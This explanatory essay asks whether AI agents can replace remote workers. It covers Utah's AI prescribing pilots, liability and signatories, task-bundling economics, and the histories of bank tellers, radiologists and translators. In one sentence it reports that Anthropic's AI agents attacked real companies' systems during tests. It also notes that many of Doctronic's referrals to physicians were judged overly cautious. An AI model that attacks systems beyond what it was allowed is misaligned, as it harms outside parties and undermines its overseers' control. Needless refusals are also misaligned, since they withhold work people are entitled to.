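The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives a different schedule for pilots of this kind. At first, two physicians approve every prescription. Weekly reviews follow, and in the long run physicians check at least 10 percent every month. To leave the first stage, a system must agree with physicians at least 95 percent of the time over hundreds of cases and refuse every case it should. On either schedule, the state gradually reduces supervision as evidence accumulates.

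The task is very narrow. The system treats adults whose acne isn't severe, and chooses from a fixed set of creams and gels using photographs and a questionnaire-like record. It can't prescribe pills, and it must turn away anyone who is pregnant. A dermatologist's job includes much more, such as recognizing skin cancer, and Nolla Health hopes to give dermatologists more time for patients with such conditions.

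Eric Bressman, a physician at the University of Pennsylvania, said that Utah's earlier pilot for prescription renewals in effect gave a medical license to something that isn't human, according to PYMNTS's *States Move to License AI Doctors as the FDA Steps Back*. The Office of AI Policy denies this. Every prescription goes out under the license of a physician, the prescriber of record, and the company must carry malpractice insurance or be able to pay claims itself. Bressman is right that software now does something only a license holder could do before, but a human's license is still at stake, so in this pilot the firm supplies the credential that its AI system lacks.

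It is less clear who would pay if a patient came to harm. The Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not decided whether the company behind a prescribing AI has the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription, mostly because the question has not come before them. Utah can waive only its own rules, and Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, told ASCO AI in Oncology that the pilot raises federal questions, including whether the app is a medical device that needed approval and whether an AI tool may prescribe at all.

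### Building a track record

An employer can use a track record to see how often someone has done similar work well. An AI agent could in principle have one too, but it takes many cases to show that serious errors are rare. If a system makes no serious errors in *n* cases, its true rate of serious errors could still be as high as about 3/*n*, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. In medicine, for example, 100 patients without a serious error would rule out rates above about 3 percent, and 500 would rule out rates above about 0.6 percent. Showing that fewer than one patient in 5,000 comes to harm would take about 15,000 cases without harm.

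A system's record on one kind of case may also be weak evidence of how it will do on another. In the renewal pilot, run by the company Doctronic, the state first let the system advance after 250 prescriptions in total, but later changed the agreement to require 250 in each group of drugs.

Reviewers also disagree with each other, which makes the record harder to interpret. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended. A second physician reviewed the rest and sided with the AI in about two-thirds of them, so at least one physician found the renewal appropriate in 97 percent of all cases. Doctronic's own physicians did these reviews, and the state has since begun an independent review.

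In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical board asked the state to suspend that pilot. The Utah Department of Commerce refused, explaining in its *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal. That was a good reason not to stop the first phase, but it doesn't address the board's concern about later phases, when the system would send renewals to pharmacies without a physician seeing each one first.

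The benefits analyst's tasks would need their own track records, and one firm could not build them all quickly because it prepares for only one enrollment period a year. A vendor with 1,000 client firms could observe 1,000 enrollment periods in a year. But vendors replace their models every few months, and a good record for the old model is only indirect evidence about the new one. Vendors can partly make up for this by running the new model on the old cases before anyone relies on it. It can be too early to rely on even very capable models without supervision. By August 2026, Claims Journal reports, Anthropic had disclosed that its AI agents had attacked real companies' systems during tests, and the company later judged that the agents had acted recklessly.

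### What an employee has to lose

An analyst who ignores a filing deadline may lose the job and struggle to find another, and one who steals from the retirement plan may go to prison. No court can imprison an AI agent, and it is an open question whether anything counts as a loss for one. A firm can switch an agent off, but there is little reason to think this prospect makes current agents careful the way fear for a career can make a person careful.

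The firm can achieve some of the purposes of sanctions by other means. Canceling a subscription removes a bad agent just as dismissal removes a bad worker, usually with less trouble. The threat of dismissal encourages care, though most good employees are careful for other reasons too. Developers can train a model to be careful, and a vendor that could lose its customers has a strong incentive to do so.

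Sanctions also show an injured person that somebody has been held responsible for the harm. A manager can apologize and pay compensation, but this may mean less if the manager neither made the decision nor watched the system that did. Prosecution is even harder to replace, because prosecutors often have to show what someone knew or intended. If an AI agent misuses retirement money without any human knowing, there may be nobody to convict.

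### A flawless agent without legal standing

If an agent never made mistakes but had no legal standing, the firm using it would have very few losses to compensate, although people also sue over correct decisions and someone would have to defend those decisions. Sanctions would have nothing to deter. The agent would still need a track record, because nobody could tell at first that it was flawless, but it would eventually build a perfect one.

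The software still could not sign a prescription or Form 5500. Some people would also prefer to deal with a person. An employee with cancer might not want to discuss the diagnosis with software, however accurate its answers about coverage. The firm could have the head of human resources take those calls, which would preserve a small part of the analyst's job but probably not the position.

People who think a human must remain can accept all this and still argue that a signature is more than a formality, because the signer should understand the decision, be able to explain it and be free to refuse. On this view, a doctor who signs a prescription without reading it has not fulfilled the law's purpose, even if the prescription is correct.

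Others reply that the law already allows one person to answer for work that many others did. Under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, the chief executive and chief financial officer of an American public company certify financial reports that thousands of employees may have helped prepare. Utah applies a similar idea to prescription renewals. Its Office of AI Policy says a physician signs and approves every one "either directly or through the protocol that physicians set for the AI system", so a physician can be responsible for a prescription without having seen it. If one signatory can answer for a hundred agents, a rule that requires a human signature preserves one signatory's role rather than a hundred jobs.

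### How many agents can one person answer for?

That depends on how long checking takes. Suppose each agent does work that would take an analyst 40 hours a week, and the signatory also works 40 hours. With a hundred agents, the signatory has 24 minutes a week for each. If *c* is the time needed to check a piece of work, as a fraction of the time a person needs to do it, and *s* is the share of the work that the signatory checks, then:

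number of agents = 1/(*c* × *s*)

If checking takes a tenth as long as doing the work, a signatory who checks everything can cover ten agents. A signatory who covers a hundred can check only a tenth of their work. If checking takes half as long as doing the work, which is plausible for a cost model whose assumptions someone has to trace, a signatory who checks everything can cover only two agents.

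The strict standard for replacing an employee requires that no person closely supervises the AI's work. If one analyst checked everything that ten agents produced, nine in ten analysts could lose their jobs, but the AI systems would not meet this standard because a person would still supervise all their work. If one analyst checked a 10 percent sample of the work of a hundred agents, the AI systems would hold most of the positions on their own, but any single mistake would have a 90 percent chance of going unchecked.

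The signatory also has to be willing to take responsibility for the agents' work. A doctor whose license depends on a hundred agents may demand fewer agents, higher pay or better insurance. Full checking can even increase the demand for professionals. In the first stage of the schedule that the Office of AI Policy describes, two physicians review each new prescription, while an ordinary appointment needs only one. However, reading a prepared case probably takes them less time than seeing a patient.

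### When every copy makes the same mistake

A hundred human analysts make different mistakes, but a hundred copies of one model may all misread the same new rule. Suppose 100 firms each use an agent with a 1 percent chance per year of missing a change in a filing requirement. On average, one firm a year will miss a change, whether or not the agents' errors are independent. If the errors are independent, more than five firms will almost never miss a change in the same year. If the agents are copies that always err together, no firm will miss a change in 99 years out of 100, and all 100 firms will miss one in the remaining year.

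Insurers worry about simultaneous losses because a hundred customers' premiums can cover one loss a year much more easily than a hundred at once. An executive at Verisk Underwriting Solutions told Claims Journal that some in the industry are discussing exclusions for cases where a single model contributes to losses at many organizations. Saini reports that Marsh's chief executive also wants to understand how AI risks add up across customers. A signatory who answers for a hundred copies of a model has the same problem on a smaller scale.

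Shared mistakes are, however, easier to find. If a signatory checks a random tenth of the work, a mistake that happens once will probably go unnoticed, but one that recurs 20 times has about an 88 percent chance of appearing in the sample (1 − 0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.88). The vendor can then correct every copy of the model at once, whereas a manager would have to retrain a hundred people. Firms could also have a different company's model check the work, though this helps only if the two models don't tend to make the same mistakes.

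### Capability or adoption?

Most of this barrier concerns adoption. Better work would not give an agent a license or make it liable in court, but a legislature could do either by changing the law. Premise 4 is false as written, because employers do need someone to answer for the work. But for a job like the benefits analyst's, the firm can usually provide that accountability, since it is already liable for mistakes and a manager already signs the filings.

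Part of the barrier does depend on capability, because a system needs less human attention when it is more reliable and better at recognizing cases it should not handle. Doctronic's system sent 28 percent of prescriptions to physicians instead of renewing them, and the physicians judged 31 percent of those referrals overly cautious. Without the overly cautious referrals, about 19 percent of prescriptions would still have needed a physician.

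## Why automating most of a job's tasks may not remove the job

If AI does 90 percent of a job, a person still holds the job, but there may be far fewer of those jobs. In May 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that if AI automates 90 percent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 percent. Gans points out that lawyers might instead have less work, so firms would need fewer of them. The outcome depends on how much more work customers want when the price falls, and on how a job's tasks depend on each other.

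### The arithmetic of nine tasks out of ten

Suppose a job has ten tasks that each take a tenth of the day. If AI takes over nine of them, the worker spends the whole day on the remaining one. Each worker can then produce ten times as much, so a firm with unchanged sales needs only a tenth of its workers.

Sales will probably rise, however, because the product gets cheaper. Economists measure the response with the price elasticity of demand, ε. If ε is the same at every price, then:

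employment after ÷ employment before = (old price ÷ new price)^ε ÷ 10

If the price falls by 80 percent, the old price is five times the new one, and employment changes as follows:

| Elasticity of demand | Sales | Employment |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 times as high | Falls 78% |
| 1 | 5 times as high | Falls 50% |
| 1.43 | 10 times as high | Unchanged |
| 1.5 | 11.2 times as high | Rises 12% |

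Imas's *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* gives a simpler rule: employment rises if the elasticity is above 1 and falls if it is below 1. This is correct if the price falls by the same percentage as the labor needed, which is 90 percent in this example. Prices usually fall by less, because firms also pay for software and offices and may keep some of the savings as profit. If the price only halved, the elasticity would have to be about 3.3 to preserve employment.

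The calculation also assumes that wages and quality stay the same, that the tenth task takes as long as before, and that the other nine take no human time. The last assumption is doubtful. *The Directions of Technical Change* (Koren, Bárány and Wohak, 2026) compares using AI to hiring a coworker, because supervising it takes some of the worker's time. If checking the nine tasks takes a tenth as long as doing them, output per worker rises about fivefold instead of tenfold.

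Even if AI did nine of the benefits analyst's ten listed tasks without help, 16.6 hours of a 40-hour week would remain, so the increase would be only about 2.4 times. The 400-person firm would want more cost models if they were cheaper, but it needs only one set of health plans, so it might cut the analyst's hours.

### Weak and strong bundles

The discussion so far has assumed that separating the automated tasks from the remaining one costs nothing. In *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*, Garicano, Li and Wu (2026) argue that AI's effect on an occupation depends on the cost of this separation. In their model, a job has two tasks, and AI can either help a worker with one of them or do it alone while a person does the other.

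A task bundle is weak if its tasks are cheap to separate. AI then takes over one task, the job becomes narrower, and employment falls if demand is inelastic enough. If separating the tasks is expensive, the bundle is strong, and the firm does better to leave both tasks with a person who uses AI to improve the work.

Garicano, in *The task is not the job*, gives three features that make a bundle strong:

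- **Unpredictable demand.** A routine call to customer service may turn out to involve a harder problem. A manager at a Chinese customer service firm that had used a specialized AI model for two years said that switching often between AI and people would cost too much in coordination.
- **Learning from one task to another.** By reconciling invoices, the benefits analyst finds out which insurer makes mistakes, which is useful when negotiating with that insurer.
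- **Joint output that is hard to measure.** If AI drafts a document and a person signs it, it may be unclear which of them caused an error.

Learning across tasks could also delay the effects of automation. In *Workflows and Automation*, Trammell (2026) shows that workers may keep doing tasks that AI could do because the practice makes them better at tasks that AI can't do. Automating the first few tasks in a group linked this way therefore adds little to output, while automating the rest adds more.

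Garicano uses bundles to explain why the US Bureau of Labor Statistics expects employment over the decade to 2034 to grow 5 percent for accountants and auditors but fall 6 percent for bookkeeping clerks. Accountants apply tax law to particular clients and are legally responsible for the audits they sign, while clerks mostly record and reconcile transactions. The explanation is plausible, but it is easy to call a bundle strong once the job has survived. To test the theory, researchers would have to measure the cost of separating a job's tasks before they knew whether the job had survived. *Luis Garicano on AI and Messy Jobs* (2026), Markus' Academy's summary of one of his talks, acknowledges that good research on which bundles will survive is lacking.

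### Chains of neighboring steps

Part of the cost of separating tasks comes from passing work back and forth between AI and people. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model a firm whose work consists of small steps in a fixed order. A worker can do a step, or AI can do it and the worker can check the result. The firm can also give AI several neighboring steps in a row, called a chain, and have the worker check only the final output. If the output is wrong, AI tries the whole chain again. The worker's expected time is:

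time to check the final step once ÷ (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)

Each q is the probability that AI gets one step right. The following example is theirs, with the times expressed in minutes:

| Step | Worker does it | Worker checks one AI attempt | AI's chance of success | Expected checking time if AI does only this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25 | 25 | 95% | 26.3 |
| Second | 6 | 3.5 | 30% | 11.7 |
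| Third | 8 | 4 | 90% | 4.4 |

If the firm considered each step separately, it would leave the first two to the worker and give the third to AI. This would take 25 + 6 + 4.4 = 35.4 minutes of the worker's time. If AI does all three, only about 26 percent of its attempts succeed, but each takes four minutes to check, so the worker's expected time is 4 ÷ (0.95 × 0.3 × 0.9) = 15.6 minutes. The firm therefore gives AI the second step even though AI usually gets it wrong and the worker could do it faster, which means people can lose tasks they do better than AI.

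This result requires that the worker can detect any mistake in the chain by checking the final output. In Epoch AI's test, someone who read only GPT-6 Astra's written findings might have missed the setup error behind them. Demirer and colleagues note that longer chains could take longer to check and still save time, provided the extra checking took less time than handling the added step separately. For work like the analyst's cost models, the extra checking might take as long or longer, because someone may have to trace every assumption.

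The order of the steps matters too. In another example, AI is fairly good at two steps and bad at two others. If the two kinds of step alternate, the firm's best option is to use no AI, and the work takes 28 minutes. If the two steps AI is good at are next to each other, AI does both and the total falls to about 24 minutes, although an exposure score would be the same in both cases.

Small improvements in AI can also have sudden effects. In an example with two steps, the firm uses no AI until the AI's quality reaches 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The firm then gives AI the easier step, and at about 0.92 it gives AI both steps.

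Demirer and colleagues found some evidence of chaining in records of how people use Claude, with AI doing neighboring tasks more often than chance would predict. Among similar tasks in different occupations, AI was about 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to do a task if it also did the one just before or after. These are correlations, and the task order for the O\*NET occupations was only estimated by a language model. Long chains were rare, as the average run was only 1.45 tasks long.

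### Where one job ends and another begins

Over a longer period, a firm can also change which tasks belong to which job. Demirer and colleagues assume that a worker with several tasks needs the skills for all of them, and that the firm pays for all those skills all day, whichever task the worker is doing. Narrower jobs avoid this expense but require more handovers between workers.

Put into dollars, one of their examples has three tasks that take one, two and two hours and require skills costing $30, $10 and $20 an hour. Handing over the work takes three hours after the first task and half an hour after the second. Suppose AI then does the first task, leaving an hour of checking that requires only a $10 skill:

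| Division of the work | Cost before AI | Cost after AI |
|---|---|---|
| Three separate jobs | $185 | $105 |
| First two tasks in one job | **$180** | $110 |
| Last two tasks in one job | $240 | $160 |
| All three tasks in one job | $300 | $200 |

Before AI, it is cheapest to combine the first two tasks into one job, because this avoids an expensive worker's three-hour handover. With AI, that handover costs less, so three separate jobs become cheapest. With other numbers, AI would make broader jobs cheaper, because one person would need fewer skills to do several tasks. The model therefore doesn't predict whether jobs in general will become broader or narrower.

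### When the remaining task becomes more valuable

Gans and Goldfarb, in *O-Ring Automation*, study jobs in which one bad task spoils the rest. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In their model, the qualities of the tasks multiply, and a worker does a task better with more time for it. If a worker starts with quality 1 on each of *n* tasks, and AI takes over *k* of them with quality θ, then:

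output = θᵏ × (n ÷ (n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose the benefits analyst spent half of each day on cost models and half on negotiating with insurers. With quality 1 on both, output is 1 × 1 = 1. If AI takes over the cost models, the analyst has twice as long to negotiate and, in this model, does it twice as well. Output is then 2θ, where θ is the quality of AI's cost models relative to the analyst's. This is higher than before if θ is more than half. If θ improves from 0.6 to 0.9, output rises from 1.2 to 1.8, so better automation of the cost models makes the analyst's negotiating worth more.

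Gans and Goldfarb conclude that exposure scores overstate job losses when tasks depend on each other in this way. They also expect firms to automate some tasks in groups, because automating one changes the benefit of automating another.

The argument is weakest in assuming that extra time improves the negotiations. An insurer that has made its final offer won't improve it just because the analyst has the afternoon free. If the extra time doesn't help, the analyst has half a day with nothing to do, and the number of analysts needed again depends on demand for their work.

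### Who can do the work that remains

Even if the remaining work becomes more valuable, its pay also depends on how many people can do it. Autor and Thompson (2025) ask in *Expertise* whether technology removes the expert or the inexpert tasks in a job. If it removes the inexpert ones, fewer people qualify for the work that remains, so wages rise and employment falls. If it removes the expert ones, more people qualify, so wages fall and employment rises.

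Accounting clerks and inventory clerks both used to spend much of their time on arithmetic and looking for discrepancies. Harford (2025) explains in *Whose job is safe from AI?* that computers took over these tasks in both jobs, but wages rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Accounting clerks still had harder problems to solve, while inventory clerks had lost the more skilled part of their work.

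Autor and Thompson tested the theory with data on more than 300 occupations from 1980 to 2018 and found the pattern they expected, according to MIT Sloan. They estimated expertise from the wording of task descriptions, assuming that expert tasks involve more specialized words. This method may underestimate skills that people describe in ordinary words, such as calming a distressed employee. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Real Impact of Automation on Jobs* (2025) reports Autor's caution that the data end before ChatGPT and can't fully predict AI's effects.

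If AI took over the benefits analyst's invoices and data entry, the theory predicts fewer and better-paid analysts. If it instead took over the cost models and the interpretation of plan rules, more people could do the remaining work, so pay would fall. The effect on employment in that case is unclear, because there would also be less work to do.

People in the same occupation can also fare differently. *Job Transformation, Specialization, and the Labor Market Effects of AI* (Freund and Mann, 2025) estimates workers' skills at 38 kinds of tasks from wages and career histories, then projects what would happen if language models automated the tasks with the highest exposure scores, mostly information processing. In this projection, the people in highly exposed office jobs who are best at those tasks leave and earn less, while those who are better at coordination and dealing with customers stay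 and earn more. The largest gains go to people who move into these jobs because the jobs no longer require a skill they lack.

These projections depend on exposure scores to identify which tasks AI will automate. The 2025 model also kept the prices of what each occupation produces fixed. In a later version that lets the whole economy adjust, Freund and Mann (2026) found that moderate exposure benefits workers on average. An analyst whom the firm hired for speed with spreadsheets could still lose the job, because the firm might keep the position but fill it with someone who negotiates better.

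### Why the last tasks may matter most

These models give reasons to expect many jobs to survive partial automation. The argument that this protection may not last has three premises:

1. The protection lasts only while some task in the job still needs a person.
2. Firms can redesign the work so that this task no longer keeps the job in existence.
3. Adopting AI has fixed costs, so firms prefer to automate whole jobs.

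*Therefore automating the last few percent of a job may eliminate more positions than automating the first ninety, and wages may rise before they fall.*

The first premise follows from the models. If the tasks AI does take no human time, automating half of a job doubles each worker's output. Going from 90 to 95 percent automation also doubles output, because it halves the work left for the person. Once AI does 100 percent of the tasks, higher demand no longer creates work for people.

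The O-ring example shows how wages could rise and then fall. Suppose AI's cost models are as good as the analyst's were, so θ is 1. The firm gets an output of 2 with the analyst and nothing without, because AI cannot negotiate. If AI then learns to negotiate with quality φ, the firm gets φ without the analyst, who now adds only 2 − φ:

| Stage | What the analyst adds |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 1 |
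| AI does the cost models but can't negotiate | 2 |
| AI negotiates half as well as the analyst originally did | 1.5 |
| AI negotiates as well as the analyst originally did | 1 |
| AI negotiates twice as well as the analyst originally did | 0 |

If pay follows the value the analyst adds, it doubles and then falls to zero. But pay may not follow that value so closely. Gans notes that wages become harder to predict once full automation is credible, because the worker may be more valuable while the firm also has a better alternative to employing them.

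The second premise is plausible for many remote jobs. A firm can include a difficult step in a chain, as in the example from Demirer and colleagues, or standardize the work. If payroll and the insurers shared one automatically updated record, the benefits analyst would have fewer mismatches to investigate. In the talk that Markus' Academy summarizes, Garicano calls unbundling the real threat to workers. If coordination gets easier, AI can take more tasks out of each job, and more people can do the little that remains, which lowers their pay.

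Garicano objects that organizations need someone who has the authority to settle matters that no contract or rule covers, and who can face consequences for the decision. But this person doesn't have to be the analyst, since the head of human resources could settle Thursday's dispute over the cost models. Gans (2026), in *Endogenous Task Bundling, Skills and Automation*, finds that a strong bundle can preserve the most expert job while automation eliminates the less expert role that used to include the automated task. Redesign also has limits, since a 400-person firm can't make its insurers change their systems.

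For the third premise, Imas imagines that automating a task costs $10 million. If 19 other tasks still need a person, the firm has to keep the worker. If it is the last task that needs a person, automating it saves the whole salary. Imas therefore thinks jobs with few tasks are at greater risk, and worries more about truck drivers than about management consultants, even though consultants have higher exposure scores. A commenter on the essay adds that firms might invest little in automating jobs with many tasks until other companies have made most of those tasks cheap to automate, and then eliminate the jobs suddenly.

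This premise is true only in some firms. An employer with 1,000 workers in the same job could automate one of 20 equal tasks, divide the remaining work among 950 people and cut its wage bill for that job by 5 percent without waiting to automate the last task. Imas's reasoning works better for a firm with one analyst, which can't as easily employ 95 percent of a person. But such a firm would buy the system from a vendor, so its fixed cost would be setting it up, not $10 million.

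A job could therefore survive the automation of most of its tasks, but that doesn't mean every job will last until AI can do all of them. The 400-person firm could cut the analyst's job much earlier by giving the remaining hours of work to someone else.

### What each model would need to have measured

To predict what will happen to a particular remote job, someone would need information that an exposure score does not contain:

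| Model | What to measure | A question about the benefits analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Demand arithmetic | Hours left, including checking, and how prices and demand change | Would managers request more cost models if each cost a fifth as much? |
| Weak and strong bundles | The time, errors and lost learning that result from separating tasks | Does the analyst negotiate worse after AI takes over the invoices? |
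| Chains and job boundaries | The order of steps, AI's reliability at each, and the time and skill needed for checking and handovers | Can the analyst find an early mistake by reading only the final report? |
| O-ring model | How much extra time improves the remaining tasks, and how much one bad task reduces the value of the others | What would twice as much time for negotiating achieve? |
| Expertise | The knowledge the remaining tasks require and how many people have it | Could a payroll clerk do what is left? |
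| Freund and Mann's model | Each worker's skill at each task | Is this analyst better at spreadsheets or at dealing with people? |
| Fixed costs | The cost of automating each task, and whether another job can absorb the rest | Does the payroll manager have time for the remaining work? |

Gans wants researchers to combine exposure scores with records of how long people spend on each task before and after a firm adopts AI, and of how well they do the tasks that remain. An employer could collect much of this in a trial. But wages also depend on what other employers do and how many people can do the remaining work, which an employer can't learn from its own records.

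The tasks may also change during the trial. A commenter on Gans's essay objects that exposure scores depend on tasks being stable units, whereas firms redraw the boundaries between tasks when they reorganize. If the firm connected its payroll system to the insurers, "investigate records the system rejects" might replace "reconcile each insurer's monthly invoice" on the analyst's list. The firm would then have to measure the new task before it could tell how much of the job was left.

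## Bank tellers, radiologists and translators

Machines can do part of the work of bank tellers, radiologists and translators. The history of these occupations is evidence about whether AI that can do some of an employee's tasks can also replace the employee. Translation is the closest of the three to fully remote work, and its history is the least reassuring.

### Bank tellers

Automated teller machines (ATMs), which American banks first installed in the 1970s, took over two of a teller's most common tasks, handing out cash and accepting deposits. Yet Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015) reports that the number of tellers rose from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of ATMs rose from 60,000 to 352,000.

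The usual explanation of how ATMs affected bank tellers comes from *Tellers, toil and technology* (Bessen, 2015). ATMs reduced the number of tellers needed at the average urban branch from 20 in 1988 to 13 in 2004, which made branches cheaper to run. Banks opened more branches to compete for customers, and the number in urban areas rose 43 percent. Tellers spent less time handling cash and more time getting to know customers and selling them financial services.

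These figures explain why most of the jobs survived, but not why their number rose. If 100 urban branches with 20 tellers each became 143 branches with 13 each, the number of tellers fell 7 percent, from 2,000 to 1,859. ATMs were not the only reason banks opened new branches. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) points out that many states were relaxing their limits on branches in the 1980s and 1990s.

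Teller jobs then began to disappear. The United States had about 600,000 tellers in 2010, according to the Ford School's *Automated Teller Machine*, and 502,700 in 2016, according to official figures that CareerPlanner reprints. By 2025 the number had fallen by about another third, to 339,200, although the government had expected a fall of only 8 percent between 2016 and 2026. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Tellers* projects 294,500 in 2035. Median pay was $25,000 to $35,000 in 2016 and $43,030 in 2025, below the median for all workers in both years.

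Oks (2026), in *Why ATMs didn’t kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did*, attributes the decline in teller jobs to mobile banking. ATMs did part of the teller's work, but customers still visited branches. Once people could deposit checks and move money by phone, many stopped visiting, and banks closed branches. Branches per person have fallen by nearly 30 percent since 2009. The Richmond Fed (2025), a regional arm of the US central bank, offers some independent but indirect support. Banks recently closed about 5 percent of branches a year in areas where customers were quickest to move their money for better interest rates, and less than 2 percent where they were slowest. The Richmond Fed connects this difference with mobile banking because younger, more educated and financially sophisticated households adopt mobile banking quickly.

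Mobile banking is probably the main cause of the decline in teller employment, but not the only one. Oks describes a slight recovery in teller employment in the late 2010s, when mobile banking was well established, and then a collapse during the pandemic. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also expects automation to reduce the number of tellers per branch. Newer ATMs can issue debit cards, and video kiosks let one teller serve customers at many locations.

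A benefits analyst could lose work the way tellers did. If employees could enroll directly with insurers through an app, the analyst would have no enrollments to enter, even if no AI system could do the rest of the job.

### Radiologists

Radiologists are doctors who interpret X-rays, CT scans and other medical images. In 2016, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that "people should stop training radiologists now". According to Smithsonian magazine's *How A.I. Will Reshape Radiology*, Hinton expected computers to replace radiologists within five years.

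AI has made rapid progress at reading images. In *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, Mousa describes CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. By 2025, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had cleared more than 700 radiology models, about three-quarters of all medical AI devices.

Most of these models look for one condition in one type of image. About 60 percent of them concern stroke, breast cancer or lung cancer, which account for a minority of scans. Their accuracy can fall by as much as 20 percentage points at a hospital that did not supply the training data. One radiologist told Mousa about a model that mistakes surgical staples for bleeding.

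Reading images is also only part of the job. A 2012 study of staff radiologists at three hospitals found that image reading took 36 percent of their time. They spent the rest on work such as supervising scans, discussing results with other doctors and teaching. Even so, if AI did all the reading and nothing else changed, 64 radiologists could do the work of 100.

The study may also not represent radiologists who work remotely. A commenter on Mousa's article objects that many radiologists now work entirely from home, reading images with almost no patient contact and little contact with other doctors. If AI could read every scan, these radiologists would have much less left to do than their colleagues in hospitals.

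Growing demand has helped keep radiologists busy. When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, radiologists at Vancouver General Hospital became 27 percent more productive with X-rays and 98 percent more productive with CT scans. No radiologists lost their jobs, according to Mousa. Doctors ordered more scans when results came back sooner, and imaging per insured American patient rose 60 percent between 2000 and 2008.

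Law and insurance also keep physicians involved. The FDA clears most imaging software only as an aid to a doctor, who must read the scan and sign the report. Software that works alone has to meet a much higher standard and reject any image it can't read reliably. One such system, IDx-DR, checks for an eye disease caused by diabetes, but only in adults who haven't already been diagnosed with the eye disease. Malpractice policies now often cover only readings that a physician has reviewed.

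Having a physician review AI's work does not guarantee better results. From 2001, the public insurer Medicare paid radiologists extra for using an early form of detection software on mammograms. In a study of 430,000 mammograms, clinics that adopted such software performed 20 percent more biopsies but found no more cancer. In Knowable Magazine's *AI won’t replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, the Stanford radiologist Curtis Langlotz says that even AI that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes a person would not, so radiologists have to evaluate each of its decisions.

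Ten years after Hinton's prediction, the number of radiologists is growing steadily, according to Smithsonian magazine. Mousa reports that their average income reached $520,000 in 2025, more than 48 percent above its 2015 level, and that training programs offered a record 1,208 positions. High pay and unfilled posts could also result from a shortage of trained doctors, so they don't show that AI has made radiologists more valuable.

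The reason the jobs survive may be changing. In 2026, Mitchell Katz, head of New York City's public hospital system, said, "We could replace a great deal of radiologists with AI at this moment." *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*, an opinion piece on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, replies that AI is not ready to do this on any meaningful scale. Neither source is neutral, since Katz runs hospitals that would save money and the site serves a profession that would lose work. If Katz is right, some jobs that survived in 2016 because the technology was limited now survive because of regulation.

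### Translators

Machine translation produces text in another language, which used to be a translator's main output. Google launched Translate in 2006 and released it as an app in 2010. Quality improved greatly from 2016 as developers adopted neural networks. According to Understanding AI's *How human translators are coping with competition from powerful AI*, Google first used the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, for translation in 2017. Translators therefore faced this kind of competition years before most office workers did.

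Translators' work has moved toward correcting a machine's draft, a practice called post-editing. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Interpreters and Translators*, translators still have to keep facts accurate, preserve the style of the original, and deal with slang and cultural references. They usually work in offices or remotely, and receive and submit their work electronically.

Official figures combine translators with interpreters, who work with speech or sign language, often in hospitals and courts. Slator, a news site for the language industry, and O\*NET OnLine's *Colorado Employment Trends* give the national figures for earlier years:

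| Year | Translators and interpreters | Median pay of employees | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 68,200 | $46,120 | Slator |
| 2023 | 78,300 | $57,090 | Slator |
| 2024 | 75,300 | $59,940 | O\*NET OnLine (jobs), Slator (pay) |
| 2025 | 73,900 | $60,170 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |

In 2016, the government expected 80,300 jobs by 2026. Employment rose at first but fell nearly 6 percent between 2023 and 2025. Before adjusting for inflation, pay rose only 0.4 percent in the last year of the table. Median pay was 25 percent above the median for all workers in 2016 and 18 percent above it in 2025.

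Machine translation could have held back translator employment even while it was rising before 2023. Oxford researchers Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labor markets in the United States after the Google Translate app appeared. Translator employment did worse where people used the service more. To check that machine translation was the cause, they used an instrumental variable, a statistical method meant to isolate differences in use unrelated to local demand for translators. They also ran placebo tests, which look for the same pattern where it should not appear.

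Frey estimates that the country added about 28,000 fewer jobs for translators and interpreters between 2010 and 2023 than it would have without machine translation. The official count in 2023 was 78,300 jobs, and adding the missing 28,000 gives about 106,000. By this rough calculation, machine translation made the occupation about a quarter smaller than it would have been, even though the number of jobs was still growing. The study measured adoption by regional interest in Google Translate, which is imprecise, and it mostly covers the years before people used chatbots to translate.

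Freelancers seem to account for most of the recent decline. Self-employed people held 32 percent of the jobs in 2023 and 28 percent in 2025, or about 25,100 and 20,700 people. That drop of roughly 4,400 equals the whole fall in employment, while the number of employees barely changed. The match is probably not exact, because the percentages are rounded and the government may have revised its estimates. Still, freelancers are the easiest translators to stop using, because a client can just stop sending them work.

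Official pay figures leave out the self-employed, so they can't show whether freelance rates have fallen. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* gives a bleaker picture than the official medians. It reports that translators' share of US employment is almost 20 percent below its peak, with most of the decline in the past five years, and that their typical wages have fallen below those of the overall workforce. It argues that even inferior tools can reduce the demand for new work and its perceived value. In a 2024 survey that Frey cites, more than three-quarters of translators feared that generative AI would reduce their incomes, although such fears are weaker evidence than a recorded fall in income.

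Suppose post-editing a machine translation of a manual takes half as long as translating it from scratch, and the client pays half as much per word. The translator then needs twice as many words to earn the same income. Cheaper translation leads people to translate more, but they can translate a website or an email without a translator. Frey reports that the US translation industry grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. That increase of about 10 percent was less than inflation, so it isn't strong evidence of booming demand.

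By the strict standard, AI has not replaced a translator if a person still edits every page. But one editor may do work that once required several translators, and some clients may decide they don't need an editor.

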